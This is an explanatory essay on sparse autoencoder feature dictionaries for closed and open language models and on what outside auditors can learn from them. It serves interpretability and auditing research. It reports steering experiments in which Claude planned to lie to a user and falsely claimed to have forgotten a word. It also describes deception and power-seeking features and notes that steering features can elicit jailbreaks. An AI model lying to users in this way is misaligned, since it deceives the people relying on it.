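# Developer-Trained Feature Dictionaries or Raw Activations: What Outside Researchers Can See Inside Closed AI Models

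## What a feature dictionary shows and what raw activations show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their models' weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are needed to run a copy of the model. People outside the company can send such a closed model a prompt and read the answer, but this tells them little about how the model produced it. To find that out, interpretability researchers have to examine the computation between the prompt and the answer.

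A developer can allow some of this without giving away the weights. It can share the model's raw activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text while producing an answer. Or it can train a second network to translate those numbers into named features, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", and let outsiders see only the features. Researchers call the collection of features a dictionary. What an outsider can learn from the dictionary alone depends on choices the developer made while training it, and how much this limits independent research depends on how dictionaries work.

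### Activations and superposition

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one list of numbers per token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 numbers each. One can picture each activation as an arrow in a space with 512 axes. Anthropic and OpenAI both took the activations for their largest published dictionaries from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

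Researchers can try to interpret an activation one entry at a time, by finding the texts that make that number large and looking for what they have in common. When an entry belongs to a single unit of the network, that unit is called a neuron. The method works for some neurons but fails for most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

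The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. One network had to store five features of differing importance in only two numbers. When all five features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon. Storing features this way causes interference between them. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, which adds error unless the network filters it out. If features rarely occur together, the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

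Superposition works much better in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of axes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a counting argument to show that once there are more features than neurons, neurons must respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far their toy networks resemble real ones. Even without superposition, there is another reason not to read single entries of the residual stream. One could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have exactly the same model, so no individual axis is special.

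So researchers look for directions instead of entries, and "feature" has come to mean a direction that stands for something. They haven't agreed on a more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively chose a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Researchers also don't know whether every feature is a single direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier findings of circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models, which no single direction can capture.

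### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool for finding the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. Its encoder turns an activation into feature values, and its decoder turns those values back into an activation. The formulas here come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which used them for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

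They first rescale the activations so that the average squared length equals $D$, the number of entries in each. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be one rescaled activation and $F$ the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes a value for every feature $i$ from 1 to $F$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

$\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is row $i$ of the encoder's weight matrix, a list of $D$ learned numbers. The dot product multiplies this row by $\mathbf{x}$ entry by entry and adds up the results. $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is therefore active only when the activation extends far enough in the direction of its row.

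The decoder adds the active features up again:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation. $\mathbf{d}_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder's weight matrix, the direction that feature $i$ contributes, and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned offset of $D$ numbers that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

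$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{mean}\Big[\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\Big]$$

The mean runs over all the training activations, and $|\cdot|$ is the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the length of the decoder column in that term, the network could reduce the penalty by making $f_i$ small and the column long.

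The sparsity penalty is needed because $F$ is larger than $D$. With more directions than axes, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum, and the penalty narrows them down by favoring sums with few active features. It is hard to know how well this works. Templeton and colleagues write that they have no ground truth to aim for, and that they use reconstruction plus sparsity as a proxy for what they want, features that people can interpret. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper on dictionaries for GPT-4, note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and be of no interest.

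*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the same problem arises in a simple case. Suppose every activation is a multiple $a$ of a single direction $\mathbf{v}$. A dictionary can reconstruct these activations with $\mathbf{v}$ itself, or with two features that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ by the same angle $\theta$ on opposite sides. When the two features are equally strong, their sideways parts cancel and they can sum to exactly $a\mathbf{v}$. Any angle below 90 degrees works, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error, and two of them can have active features that hardly overlap. The proof concerns TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature values and set the others to zero. The loss above would be lower for the single direction, because its penalty would be $a$ for that direction and $a/\cos\theta$ for the pair. Real activations also vary along many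 directions at once. Still, a developer's report of a small reconstruction error does not establish that the dictionary's features are the ones the model uses.

### What the trainer decides

Much of what ends up in a dictionary follows from choices its trainer makes before or after running the optimisation:

- The layer fixes which stage of the computation the dictionary describes (halfway through for Claude 3 Sonnet, five sixths of the way for GPT-4).
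- The training text fixes which concepts turn up often enough for the SAE to learn them.
- The number of features fixes how finely the dictionary can divide concepts and how rare a concept can be and still get an entry.
- The sparsity setting, which is $\lambda$ in Anthropic's loss and $k$ in OpenAI's TopK, fixes how many features share the description of one token.
- The labelling method fixes the words by which everybody else will know each feature.

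Labelling is the last step and is now mostly automatic. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues followed, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's values on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The labels for the first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (the number 5, and more weakly personal names). A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored highly.

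An outsider who receives features has to accept all five of the developer's choices, whereas one who receives raw activations has to accept only the first, which layers to share.

### A three-number example

Suppose a model's activations have three entries, and the activation on some token is (3, 1, 2). The developer's dictionary has two features, one along the first axis and one along the second, with all offsets at zero. The encoder returns 3 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 1, 0).

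The squared length of the original is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and that of the rebuilt vector is 9 + 1 = 10, so the dictionary keeps 10/14, or 71%. That may sound respectable. But suppose the third axis stands for a concept the researcher cares about. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that someone trains directly on activations to detect one chosen concept, could read a 2 there from the raw activation. In the features there is nothing to read. The missing (0, 0, 2) is the reconstruction error, and no percentage for the dictionary as a whole indicates which concepts fell into it. (The same goes for loss recovered, the share of a model's predictive ability that survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones.)

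The activations (3, 1, 2), (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −5) also cannot be distinguished from their features, because all three give the values 3 and 1. Someone with the raw activations can compute the features of any dictionary whose encoder they have, or train another dictionary, but someone with only the features cannot, in general, recover the activations. With the decoder, they can compute $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If they also have the encoder weights, each active feature gives one equation about $\mathbf{x}$, and each inactive one gives only an upper limit. Fifty active features would give only 50 equations for a list of 512 numbers, leaving it badly underdetermined. The equations come close to determining the list only as the number of active features approaches the number of entries, which a sparse dictionary avoids.

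However, a missing label is weaker evidence than a missing direction. Suppose the second feature in the example instead points along (0, 1, 2), scaled to length 1. The encoder now returns 3 and about 2.24, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 1, 2) exactly. The third-axis concept has no entry of its own, but the second feature combines it with the second-axis concept. Someone who sees only the value 2.24 and a label cannot separate the two, while someone with the decoder can multiply 2.24 by the direction's third entry, 0.89, to recover the 2. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about a real dictionary, where features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without a feature for it.

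If the reconstruction error were only noise, outsiders would lose nothing by not seeing it. Engels and colleagues examined the error in published dictionaries for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and found that a linear function of the raw activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its size. The share of the vector ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. Noise would not be this predictable, and they interpret theаresult as evidence that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn large regions of the activation space. They do not show which concepts lie in those regions, or that any of them bears on safety. Running this test requires raw activations.

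Still, a dictionary is more than a degraded copy of the activations. Raw activations are unlabelled, and a probe finds only what its maker thought to look for and had examples of. A trained dictionary also contains candidate features that nobody set out to find. While studying deception, Templeton and colleagues came upon a feature for internal conflict that they say they might not have predicted. They also built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to identify certain features. They could not interpret the probes' directions, and adding most of these directions to the model's activations failed to steer its behaviour. They limit that result to probes built from very few examples, and I expect larger labelled sets would narrow the difference between probes and features.

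### Four things a developer can hand over

Between publishing nothing and publishing everything, a developer has four distinct things to offer.

| Level | What the outside researcher receives | What this makes possible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels and example texts | A description of each feature and passages that activate it | Judging whether a label fits the passages | The features' behaviour on any other text |
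| 2. Feature values on the researcher's own prompts | The strength of each feature on each token | Testing labels on new text, and searching for features that respond to a concept | The directions behind the features, and the reconstruction error |
| 3. The dictionary's weights | The encoder and the decoder | Comparing directions, and rebuilding activations from feature values | The reconstruction error |
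| 4. Raw activations | The model's own numbers at the layers on offer | Measuring the error, training linear probes, training a new dictionary | The model's weights, and any layers the developer leaves out |

At level 1, a researcher studying the "stop" feature sees passages that fit its label, because those are the passages on display. At level 2, the same researcher can type "the bus stop" and see that the feature stays at zero even though the label fits. Templeton and colleagues found that checking whether a feature is active whenever its label applies was harder to do at scale than checking whether the label fits the passages that activate the feature.

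When the model is closed, level 3 is of little use without level 2, because an encoder without activations has nothing to encode. Even with both, the researcher gets (3, 1, 0) and cannot tell that a 2 is missing. With an open model, anyone can run the model and compute the activations. In June 2024, OpenAI released the full autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old open model, and a feature viewer for GPT-4, which is closed, according to its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

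What a researcher can do with level 4 access depends on how many activations the developer provides. Activations from a few hundred prompts may be enough to train a probe, but training a dictionary takes far more. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for a model with a single layer, and OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. Raw activations also don't include the developer's own dictionary, so a researcher who wants to check that dictionary needs levels 3 and 4 together. Steering requires separate permission, which a developer can grant or refuse at any level, because it changes the model's computation instead of only reading it.

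The access scales auditors now use do not make these distinctions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some internals) and white-box (full internals). Its table of methods lists viewing inner activations as grey-box and full access to activations, including the ability to change them, as white-box, but has no entry for feature dictionaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts "some activation patterns" as grey-box. That phrase could cover a day's raw activations from one layer or a web page of labelled features.

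## Dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: size and partial publication

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published part of a dictionary for a closed model. Both gave outsiders something closer to the web page of labelled features than to raw activations. But the researchers who trained the dictionaries had full access to the models and measured some of what the dictionaries left out.

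### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many entries were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead share | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
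| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Some of the features counted as dead may just be very rare. A feature that activates at random on an average of one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. It would take a longer sample to tell such a feature apart from a useless entry.

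A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. A larger dictionary can also contain concepts that a smaller one lacks. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, and the researchers found nothing similar in that part of the smallest dictionary.

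### Which concepts got a feature

To test how complete the dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues gave the model prompts that each contained one concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features with the highest values on the last token, and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each. A person then judged whether any label specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to. For Feynman, a label about mid-20th-century physicists would fail unless it added something like "especially Richard Feynman", which would barely pass.

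Coverage improved as the dictionaries grew, but the largest one still had clear gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so.

They then looked at what decides whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each concept's name appears in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The count is rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that appear rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar in all four categories.

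A dictionary has an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the three dictionaries, that is about one mention per 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for all three sizes fell approximately on the same S-shaped curve.

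This test can miss a feature that exists, because the feature may have ranked sixth on the prompt or Sonnet may have labelled it badly. Several broader features may also identify a borough together, as with New York City. But an outsider working from labels would have the same problems, so the test seems a reasonable guide to what they could look up, even if it underestimates what the dictionary encodes.

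It is also unclear whether a concept's presence in the dictionary depends on how common it is in the dictionary's training text or in the text Anthropic used to pretrain Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two effects because the texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The difference matters to outsiders because, if the effect comes from the dictionary's training text, a developer could keep a concept out of the dictionary by filtering that text, without changing what the model knows about the concept.

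### Rare concepts that bear on safety

The rule gives a rough idea of what to expect for safety-related concepts, though none of the four categories has much to do with safety. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. That is about 85 times as many as their largest one had. Compute scales with features times training steps, so if the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features, as they suggest, compute grows with the square of that number. Reaching a billion live features would then take roughly 7,000 times the compute, assuming the dead share stayed the same. They think finding every feature in Sonnet with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

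The published list of safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests which concepts are common enough to get their own feature. It has 14 entries under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, including one for smallpox and one for modifying viruses to spread more easily, both of which people write about a great deal. A little-known precursor chemical or a particular laboratory step is less likely to have a feature. An auditor might then be able to see that a prompt concerns biological weapons, but not that it concerns a critical laboratory step.

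The text used to train these dictionaries included no conversations in the format that Anthropic uses to train Claude as an assistant. It may therefore contain no examples of behaviour that the model learned during that later training.

Some evidence suggests that this is less serious than it sounds. Some features in the dictionaries are active across a wide variety of such conversations, and features learned from text alone also respond to matching images. The feature for security vulnerabilities responds both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues hope that a feature learned from abstract discussion of a safety concern will also respond to actual instances. This seems plausible for deception, which is common in stories, but less so for behaviour that nobody has written about.

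### What the deception and power-seeking features show

The features that drew the most attention have names like "Treacherous turns" and "Biding time / hiding strength". Their example texts are mostly about people. The texts for treacherous turns include ones about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition and a prosecutor who goes back on a deal, and those for biding time read like film subtitles about revenge.

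Feature names vary within the paper. In the appendix, where Claude wrote most of the descriptions, the feature for treacherous turns has the label "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Another feature is called "Developing biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. An auditor who had only the first label might take the feature as a sign that someone is making a weapon, but might think of a policy paper if given only the second.

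Templeton and colleagues studied features both through example texts and by steering the model. When they set a feature for secrecy to five times its highest observed value, Claude's scratchpad contained a plan to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and replied that it could not forget.

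These experiments are good evidence that the directions can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the directions do in ordinary use, because interesting effects typically required feature values outside the range observed on the training text. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while several related features would normally be active together. They also changed only the part of each activation that the dictionary reconstructed and left the reconstruction error in place, so the steered model could still use whatever the dictionary had missed.

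"Scaling Monosemanticity" cautions that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that a model trained on countless stories of betrayal and killer robots should be expected to have features for them. It states that the work does not show any of the features to be useful for safety. When the researchers asked the model about itself, the active features included one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The paper notes that the model might use such a feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

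Templeton and colleagues next want to know when the features activate, for instance during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or when the model gives advice on making weapons. They also name two ways the features could mislead people. A poorly trained dictionary might group ideas about dishonesty in a way that another dictionary would not, or a feature's effects might differ from what its example texts suggest. They had seen no evidence of either. People who have only the labels and example texts cannot investigate these questions, because doing so takes new prompts, steering or a second dictionary.

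### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead by the same 10-million-token test. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many features in total.

The share is low partly because the training loss includes an extra term. When a feature has been silent for, typically, 10 million tokens, this term trains it to reconstruct part of what the other features missed. This keeps many entries from being useless, but it also works against features for very rare concepts, which are silent for long stretches too. The authors describe one active token in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum density", but add that the extra term may be weak enough to let some features go lower. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have appeared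 only about 40 times in the whole training run.

To measure how much of GPT-4's ability the dictionary preserves, they ran the model with rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. On the usual measure, loss recovered, the dictionary scored 98.2%. The formula is:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{rebuilt}}$ is its loss with rebuilt activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when every entry of the activation is zero. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. With an invented normal loss of 2 and loss with zeros of 12, a score of 98.2% corresponds to a loss of 2.18. How much the extra 0.18 matters depends on how much training it takes to lower the loss by that amount.

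Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 running on the dictionary is equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They report the 98.2% in a footnote. Anthropic's 65% measures variance in the activations, so we can't use these numbers to compare the quality of the two companies' dictionaries. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

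OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the boroughs test used 61 sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as the sentiment of product reviews, people's occupations and ethical judgements. For each set, Gao and colleagues looked for the single feature that best predicted the answers. The GPT-4 dictionaries improved on this test during training and beat a baseline of single entries of the residual stream. This is a weak baseline because single entries have no special meaning. A linear probe on the whole activation, which an outsider with raw activations would train, would have been a more demanding comparison. Gao and colleagues say that the test rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

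OpenAI's researchers looked for safety-relevant features in a dictionary for GPT-2 small. They quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content, and suppressing the profanity feature made the model swear much less. The GPT-4 features they describe in their paper are of another kind, such as one for algebraic rings.

The GPT-4 dictionary also has limits that matter particularly for safety work. It was trained on passages of only 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. Its developers say this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Deception that develops over a long conversation, for example, would not fit in one passage. For a large fraction of features, especially GPT-4's, a random sample of the texts that activate the feature did not point to one clear concept.

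### What outsiders could see

Readers of Anthropic's paper could browse features with their labels, their strongest example texts and a random sample of weaker ones. The random sample is useful because it can show where a label fits less well, which readers would miss if they saw only the top 20 texts. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the label for each of four easily interpreted features. The strongest all matched, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

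An interactive map also showed which features have similar directions. This provides slightly more than level 1 but far less than level 3, which requires the encoder and decoder. The browser also had gaps. The researchers did not link to the examples for a general harm feature because they found the texts too unpleasant. That feature contributed most to a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine.

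Level 2 would have required little new engineering. According to the paper's list of contributions, staff had built tools for entering prompts, seeing which features are active and steering the model. Anthropic would have had to let outsiders use these tools and pay to run them.

Even level 2 access would not show which features most affect the model's answer, because these are often not the most active ones. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal changed the answer most, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. On this prompt and one other, a feature's strength had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of removing it. An estimate called attribution had a correlation of 0.81, but it uses gradients, which describe how the output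 would change if the activation changed slightly. Computing gradients requires the model itself.

OpenAI offered even less for GPT-4. According to a notice in its feature viewer, only 65,536 features were available. Gao and colleagues describe the viewer as covering the dictionary of 16 million, so these are almost certainly a subset of it, about 0.4%. If "16 million" means 2 to the power of 24, in line with the powers of two elsewhere in the paper, the share is exactly one in 256.

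Neither the notice nor the paper explains how OpenAI chose the subset. If the choice was random, a concept with ten features in the full dictionary had about a 4% chance of having any of them in the viewer. Failing to find a deception feature there would therefore be almost no evidence about whether GPT-4 represents deception.

According to the same notice, the example texts came from The Pile, a public collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training text. Anthropic similarly substituted The Pile and Common Crawl, a public web archive. OpenAI's version of The Pile leaves out several parts, including film subtitles, so a feature that responds mostly to dialogue may look weaker or stranger in the examples than it is.

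Simon Willison, a software developer who tried OpenAI's viewer on the day of its release, found a feature that seemed to cover three subjects: divine approval, talking to a doctor about prescription drugs, and reports sent to the Admiralty. The three may have something in common that other texts would make obvious, or the feature may just be a mixture. There is no way to find out with only the viewer, which gives level 1 access to a small part of the dictionary. OpenAI conceded that it had no good way to check such interpretations either.

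Outsiders have level 3 access to the GPT-2 small dictionaries, however, and level 4 if they run the model. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring dictionaries, hosts one of them on its page *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, with 131,072 features and instructions for loading it. A researcher can use it to check OpenAI's training method, but not to check whether a particular GPT-4 feature has the right label.

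### Later releases

In 2025, Anthropic published features from Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI published features from GPT-4o, both newer closed models. Anthropic's 2026 system cards cite features as safety evidence. To test features on their own text, outsiders also need a copy of the model or someone to run it for them.

Open models no longer have this problem. In 2026, Neuronpedia's list included dictionaries from Google DeepMind for Gemma 3 and from Alibaba for Qwen. It also included some for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which Neuronpedia credits to Andy Arditi rather than OpenAI. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can train a dictionary like these, choose the training text, and keep the raw activations to check the dictionary against.

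## Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama: features removed on purpose

The gaps in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 came mostly from their limited size and their training text. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, also deliberately removed features from the dictionaries it trained on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. It let people use these dictionaries through a hosted interface from September 2024. Goodfire had not trained Llama, but its users were in much the same position as outside researchers who study a closed model through its developer's dictionary, because they could see only the features Goodfire had decided to keep.

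### What Goodfire took out

Goodfire's first version was a chat window for Llama 3 8B that showed users which features had influenced an answer and let them turn those features up or down. In the post that introduced it, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire reports filtering out "a significant portion of harmful features". It also filtered example texts, user inputs and model outputs that violated its "API categories", which the post does not list.

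In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire wrote in its safety policy for Ember that it had removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviors. It has not published definitions of these three categories or explained whether a person, a classifier or a language model applied them.

A filter that removes features based on their labels will make mistakes where the labels are wrong. Anthropic's biological weapons feature, for example, has two labels, and such a filter might well remove the feature under one and keep it under the other.

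The only counts of removed features are in Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from December 2024. These counts include dead features, which Goodfire removed at the same time. Goodfire does not give the size of either dictionary, but *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of lying in language models, lists each at 65K features.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
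|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Features in the dictionary | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Features active on an average token (L0) | 91 | 121 |
| Share removed, including dead features | about 30% | about 3.5% |

If "65K" means 65,536, Goodfire removed about 19,700 features from the smaller model's dictionary and about 2,300 from the larger one's. These are upper limits on the number of harmful features. Both dictionaries were trained on the same collection of chats, so it would be odd if one had almost nine times as many harmful features as the other. Most of the 19,700 were probably dead, but Goodfire has not published how many were dead and how many were harmful.

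According to the same post, most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, and Goodfire attributes this to the chats it trained on. It has not published a list of the removed features or their subjects.

### Whether users could tell

Ember's users were unlikely to notice that a particular feature was missing. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* describes a search that compared the user's query with the feature labels and returned the closest matches, ten by default. Someone searching for a removed concept would presumably have got ten loosely related features instead of an empty list. Goodfire's older reference guide shows that each feature also included its position in the dictionary, so a patient user might have found gaps in the numbering. Neither document describes a marker that could have distinguished removed features from dead ones.

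The model's answers would not have revealed the removal either. Goodfire's steering, like Anthropic's, kept the reconstruction error. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 1, 2), if the trainer deletes the second feature, the rebuilt activation changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 0) and the error from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 1, 2). Their sum is still (3, 1, 2), so the model uses the deleted concept as before. Ember returned feature values but no raw activations, so its users could not compute this error.

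In January 2025, Goodfire published the weights of both dictionaries. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* does not mention removed features, but the download page for each dictionary has the notice "Toxic features were removed prior to the release of this SAE." On both pages, Goodfire invites safety researchers to ask for the missing features by email. In June 2026, Goodfire's list of downloads still had the January 2025 versions and no fuller ones.

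Judging by the size of the larger file, Goodfire seems to have blanked the removed features' entries instead of deleting them. An encoder and a decoder for 65,536 features, with 8,192 numbers per activation and four bytes per number, take up 2 × 65,536 × 8,192 × 4 bytes, or 4.29 GB. The file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 GB, but it would be about 4.1 GB if 3.5% of the entries had been deleted. Anyone with the file could check this and count the blanks, but the count would again include dead features as well as harmful ones.

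Neuronpedia, a feature browser that now hosts this dictionary, shows even less, with no label and no known activations for feature 978. It tested the features on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens in total. Feature 978 could be one that Goodfire removed, one that never worked, or one too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

Researchers with the open dictionary and Llama's weights can look for removed features in a way that was not possible on Ember, because they can compute the raw activations. They could run the model on descriptions of crimes and on neutral text of similar style, then compare the reconstruction errors. If a removed feature would have been active on the crime descriptions, its direction should be part of the error on them. The error would also include other things the dictionary failed to learn, so the result would be suggestive at best.

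### Choices made for steering

Goodfire's other choices also shaped what users saw, and it made most of them with steering in mind. It trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. For the 2024 preview, it had also tried web text, which produced interesting features that transferred less well to chat. Its explanation is that many features that affect a chatbot's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, which web text lacks. (Training text also affects whether a dictionary contains a feature for refusing requests.)

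Mixing chats with web text and other sources gave more varied features, but far more of them were dead or very rare, and the rest seemed less useful for steering. Goodfire suspects that there were too few training examples for each feature. It therefore gave up some variety to get features that people could use to change a chatbot's behaviour. The 70B dictionary still has groups of features for physics, programming and biomedicine, but it could only learn subjects that people asked chatbots about.

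Training the dictionary on a single layer was another compromise. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with small, sparse dictionaries near the middle of the model, while detecting a concept is likely to need larger ones at early or late layers. An auditor checking whether a prompt makes the model represent a crime needs detection, so would probably have chosen a different dictionary. Goodfire also found that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire suggests that the ineffective features may be partly in layers the dictionary does not cover.

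Claude wrote the labels after reading examples from across each feature's range of values. Goodfire warns that this method worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which are often active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude tended to describe the token and miss what the model was storing there.

There are few figures on the dictionaries' quality. Goodfire defines a measure called fidelity but gives no value for any of its dictionaries. As written, the measure is one minus loss recovered, so lower is better despite the name. For the open release, Goodfire also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered answers from 0 to 10, but did not publish the scores.

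An example in Goodfire's post on the 70B model suggests caution about scores of this kind. Goodfire steered Llama to talk like a pirate while describing the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the judge model, which had been asked only about coherence and pirate style, still gave a high score.

### What removal prevents and what it costs

The case for removing harmful features is that users could steer the model with them to produce harmful text. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and concluded that steering particular features can elicit jailbreaks and additional capabilities. A user with a labelled control for graphic violence doesn't need to find a clever prompt. Goodfire also ran the model itself, so its own service would have produced the harmful text.

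But Goodfire saw little risk beyond offensive text. In December 2024, it wrote that open dictionaries for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. The company said it would develop safety evaluations as its work scaled up. The argument for filtering is stronger for a model that can meaningfully help someone build a weapon.

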